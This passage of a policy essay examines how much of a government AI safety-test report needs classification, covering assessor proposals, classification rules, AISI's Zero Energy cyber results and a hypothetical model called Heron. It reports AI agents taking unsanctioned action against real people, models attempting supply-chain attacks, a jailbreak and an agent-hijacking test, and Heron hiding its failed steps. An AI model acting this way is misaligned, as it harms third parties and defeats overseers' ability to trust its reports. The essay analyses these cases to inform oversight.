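METR could not use its methods on a classified finding unless its staff had clearances and a need to know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, October 2026) is the most specific proposal to fill this gap. Liu mainly criticizes the June White House order for having the NSA director both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decide which models exceed it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake.

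Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These are nonprofits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that do long-term research for a government sponsor. They already have secure buildings and cleared experts, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when authorising cloud services that outside assessors have examined.

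The plan would stop developers from choosing their own reviewers, but the assessors would depend on the government. The Defense Department would appoint them, and the NSA sponsors one center on Liu's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Its mathematicians could probably find errors in a benchmark, but it would be hard for them to tell the public that their sponsor was hiding too much. The plan is also mainly about whether the tests are accurate, so an assessor could confirm that a threshold was sensible without asking whether it needed to be secret.

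| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Speed | Power to order release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own reviewers | None | Full | Up to a year for a first decision on a public request, often longer | Yes |
| Appeals panel | Officials from six bodies, deciding by majority | Full | Often years | Yes, unless the president reverses it |
| Public Interest Declassification Board | Appointed by the president and congressional leaders | Classified records, for reviews that Congress requests | No fixed deadline | No |
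| Biosecurity board, in the H5N1 case | Outside experts chosen by the government | Full manuscripts and a classified briefing | Months | No |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Government agencies only | Flaws that agencies submit | Days or weeks | Yes, usually to the software's maker |
| METR at Anthropic | Nonprofit that the company admits | Broad, with some exclusions | About three weeks to three months | No, but it can question redactions publicly |
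| Research centers, as Liu proposes | Independent of developers, dependent on the Defense Department | Classified tests | Would have to fit a 30-day review | No |

Liu's other proposal would do more for openness. NIST would consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and then publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that receive a model early. A company that did not qualify could see why, and checking would not require a security clearance.

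With some of METR's rights, the assessors could also report publicly that they disagreed with a classification, describe the kind of information involved, and state whether it affected their conclusions, without revealing the information itself. They could take the disagreement to the appeals panel as well, which would need a deadline of weeks for such cases.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members hold clearances, shows that outside review can work. While preparing a 2014 report on NSA surveillance, it persuaded the intelligence agencies to declassify more than 100 facts so that the public could follow its reasoning, though it could not order them to. The board also depended on the president's willingness to leave its members in place, and in January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

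## Which parts of a safety-test report need to be secret?

Most of a safety-test report can usually be public. The exceptions are details that would help someone carry out an attack, such as an unpatched flaw, and details that reveal the weak points of a real network. Many of these need protection for only weeks or months. US classification rules already let officials separate them from the rest of a report. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that a government can publish detailed results within weeks of a test.

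### Tools for keeping secrecy narrow

The 2009 White House order requires officials to mark each portion of a classified document, normally each paragraph, with its own level. The document takes the level of its most sensitive portion, so a 60-page report with one Top Secret paragraph has "Top Secret" on its cover. The portion marks show a later reader that the rest is harmless. This works only if the writers keep sensitive facts together, because every paragraph that mentions a classified flaw becomes secret too.

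A classification guide lists what to classify in a particular program, at what level, why and for how long. A senior official approves it in advance, and staff apply it when they write reports. An entry can be narrow, such as "Numerical results of Test 4: Secret until the agency retires Test 4", which protects one set of results for a limited time. A broad entry such as "AI evaluation methods: Secret" could cover almost anything the program produces. Agencies have to review their guides at least every five years, which is too slow for AI. A guide reviewed in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, might not be reviewed again until December 2026.

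Officials can also write an unclassified summary of a secret report. The 2009 order requires them, where practicable, to put classified material in a separate addendum if it makes up only a small part of a document. But a summary may be accurate and still mislead. "Testers found some weaknesses" could describe a trivial problem or a severe one. Someone should therefore read both versions and confirm that they support the same conclusion, as METR tried to do with Anthropic's August risk report.

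Another approach is to publish a threshold but keep the test methods secret. De Mooy points out that export rules did this for decades with encryption, using key length as the threshold. In the 1990s companies could usually export common software with keys of up to 40 bits after a quick review, and the current rules still treat 56 bits as a dividing line. A company could count the bits in its keys without knowing how the NSA broke codes.

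A public threshold also lets outsiders show that it is out of date, which they could not do if it were secret. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

For AI, De Mooy wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will qualify. She warns that developers can stay just below a threshold based on computing power, the simplest kind, and that additional training that takes little computing power can give a model new abilities without crossing the threshold.

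A threshold can also describe an ability in words. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber risk covers models that can independently develop and carry out new attacks on protected targets, according to the summary in Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). This description is less exact than a number of bits, but outsiders can still argue about whether a model meets it.

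### Ten-year secrets and six-month findings

If an official can't identify an earlier date or event for declassification, the information stays classified for 10 years by default, or up to 25 if it is sensitive enough. A test result classified in December 2026 would normally stay secret until December 2036. But the official could choose an earlier event, such as the release of a software fix or the retirement of a test, so the existing rules already allow a result to be kept secret for only 90 days.

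Findings about what AI models can do lose their value to an adversary much faster than that. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that such results did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

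Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects open models comparable to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to appear during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If he is right, a ten-year secrecy period for information about what Astra can do will be about nine years too long.

Some findings stay sensitive much longer than test scores do. A working method for making a dangerous virus could be just as harmful in 2036, and a weakness in encryption matters for as long as adversaries hold encrypted messages they have recorded. A single expiry date for the whole report would either keep the scores secret too long or release the virus method too early, so each item needs its own date.

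### What the UK published about Astra

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results of its hardest cyber test so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately leave a way in. The models had to obtain an encoded form of an administrator's password. AISI published:

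- **Success rates.** GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical problem cut one other run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.
- **Cost.** The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra the figures were 42.6 hours and $429.
- **Test conditions.** AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and turned off internet access. The network had automated protection but no human defenders. One Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked the latest patches.
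- **Its own setup error.** A wrongly configured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no login credentials.

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's acknowledgment that the models started from "a position of assumed compromise". The test is therefore better evidence of what they can do inside a network than of whether they can get in from outside. Omitting the starting position would have made the result sound more impressive but easier to misinterpret.

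AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and because its test had no active defenders, it could not test whether the models would go undetected. Help Net Security's summary only outlines the attack. It mentions research on protocols, operating systems and cryptography but gives no steps that a reader could copy.

AISI also wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. AISI probably meant that its test underestimated the models, not that it was hiding stronger results, because it also noted that better tools or a larger budget could improve their performance.

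AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on November 10–13, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and published the results only 18 days after testing ended. In a companion post, the cyber security centre advised organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier and to patch software within hours instead of days. Defenders could act on that advice without knowing how the models had carried out the attack.

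The decision to publish was easier because the network was fictional, so revealing a mistake in its router endangered nobody. A detailed account of an attack on a real bank could have put that bank at risk.

AISI has also disclosed a more embarrassing failure, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a 2026 exercise with seven models. AISI said it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It later published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through other people's software, and an account of its security changes. An agency could easily have cited security as a reason to withhold all of this.

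AISI does not publish everything. A broader report on trends draws on research into more than 30 models, but AISI based some of the results on representative subsets of its tasks.

### CAISI's earlier practice

Before June 2026, CAISI similarly published test results while keeping some of the tests private. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, also published joint evaluations with AISI, covering Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

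The public learned about CAISI's work on an American product's flaws from the product's developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. CAISI combined these flaws with a trick for hijacking the AI, and its test attack succeeded about half the time. A real attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI published its account in September 2025, after working with CAISI on the product in July.

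Both institutes had therefore published useful results without revealing their private tests. The White House changed policy when it halted CAISI's reports, and nothing in the earlier reports suggests that they had disclosed too much.

### Eight decisions about an invented report

Suppose a US agency finishes testing Heron, a hypothetical model, on March 1, 2027. In 9 of 12 attempts, Heron took over a simulated network that the testers had partly copied from a real military system. It also discovered a previously unknown flaw in a popular backup program. The testers found a way around Heron's safeguards. In some runs, Heron hid its failed steps, which the developer traced to a late stage of training that rewarded the model for finishing quickly.

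The agency agrees that the developer can release Heron on March 15 if it repairs the safeguards and stops Heron from examining backup software until a fix is available.

| Item | Decision | Reason | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: taking over a hardened network in at least half of attempts, without human help | Publish | Developers can tell whether the rule applies to them; attackers learn nothing they can use | September 1, 2027 |
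| Test questions | Classify | They reveal weak points in a military network | March 1, 2028, or when the military replaces the network, if sooner |
| Overall score: 9 of 12 | Publish at release | Customers and defenders can judge the risk | September 1, 2027, after a retest |
| Method of drawing out ability | Summarise | Readers need to know the time, budget and types of tools; the working code could help attackers | September 1, 2027 |
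| Unpatched flaw | Delay | The program's maker needs time to fix it | May 30, 2027, or when a fix is available, if sooner |
| Safeguard weakness | Summarise | Users should know that the safeguards failed; the exact method may work on other models | April 30, 2027 |
| Training change | Summarise, if the developer agrees | Other developers can avoid the mistake without seeing the full recipe | March 1, 2028 |
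| Release decision and conditions | Publish at release | The public can check how the agency used its influence | June 15, 2027 |

It is better to keep the test questions secret than the threshold. A developer that knew the questions could game the test by training its model to do badly on it, even if the threshold were secret.

If the questions had not copied a real system, the agency could simply have kept them private until it retired the test, but it might have had trouble refusing a FOIA request for them. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court narrowed an exemption that agencies had used to withhold sensitive but unclassified records, and pointed to classification as one alternative. Officials therefore have an incentive to classify questions even if disclosure would probably do little damage. Congress could reduce that incentive by creating a narrow exemption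 for government AI tests that are still in use.

The score should be published with the summary of the testing method. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes how capable a model appears, so a score of "9 of 12" means little unless readers know that limit. Outside testers already publish scores of this kind. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 86 of 226 cyber challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

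Classifying the flaw would be a mistake, because the agency has to explain it to the backup program's engineers, who probably lack clearances. OpenAI has dealt with a similar problem. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that after Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, the company disclosed the discovery but withheld the product names and attack details while the systems might still be unpatched.

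The agency could not classify the cause of Heron's dishonesty, because the developer found it with its own staff and money. A summary might disclose only that rewarding speed late in training had taught the model to hide failures. The developer may resist even that, since it suggests how it trains its models, but a rival would gain little from one sentence about a training problem.

De Mooy proposes a fixed list of outcomes for the release decision, including release with conditions and a limited delay, each with written reasons. That would make it easier to notice if an agency treated two similar models differently.

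Only one of these eight items needs classification. The proportion in a real report could be quite different, especially if the test concerned biological weapons.

### When harmless facts reveal a secret together

The strongest objection to these decisions is that an adversary will read the published items together with everything else it knows. Howard Morland worked out the design of a hydrogen bomb partly by combining public facts, and in December 2026 outsiders used clues in official guidance to guess which encryption was at risk.

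Courts take the argument seriously. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of institutions that took part in secret research on controlling human behavior, because the names might help someone identify individual researchers.

The objection exposes a mistake in the table. The published release conditions bar Heron from examining backup software. An attacker could infer that Heron had found a flaw in such a program and start looking for it weeks before the fix. The agency should instead announce "one temporary restriction on security work" and wait until May 30 to name the type of software. Changing that one sentence solves the problem, and the rest of the report can stay public.

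The identity of the military network is harder to protect. If the summary of the testing method names the specialised products that Heron had tools to attack, a foreign intelligence service might compare them with public contract notices and work out which network the testers had copied. The agency could describe the tools more generally, but no review can remove the risk completely, because the agency can't know what else the foreign service has already collected.

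An omission can also be a clue. If the agency normally publishes a section on software flaws but holds it back for Heron, readers will guess that Heron found one. The agency could avoid this by delaying that section for 90 days in every report, whether or not the testers found a flaw.

The same argument favors publishing the threshold. Suppose the agency keeps the number secret but tells developers whether their models are covered. If a developer's model succeeds in 45% of its own simulated attacks and isn't covered, and its next model succeeds in 55% and is covered, the developer can guess that the threshold is near 50%. The estimate is rough because the developer's tests differ from the agency's, but it improves with every answer. A company that submits many models would gradually learn a rule that its smaller competitors could not see.

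An agency that withholds a fact because it could reveal a secret when combined with other facts should have to write down those facts and the secret they would reveal. Otherwise, officials could use this reason to withhold almost any fact. A cleared reviewer could then check whether removing or rewording one fact would protect the secret, and the agency could publish that fact once the secret had expired.

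Sometimes no rewording will be enough. If Heron's score would itself help an adversary identify the military network, officials would have good grounds to classify the score until the military had replaced or repaired the network.
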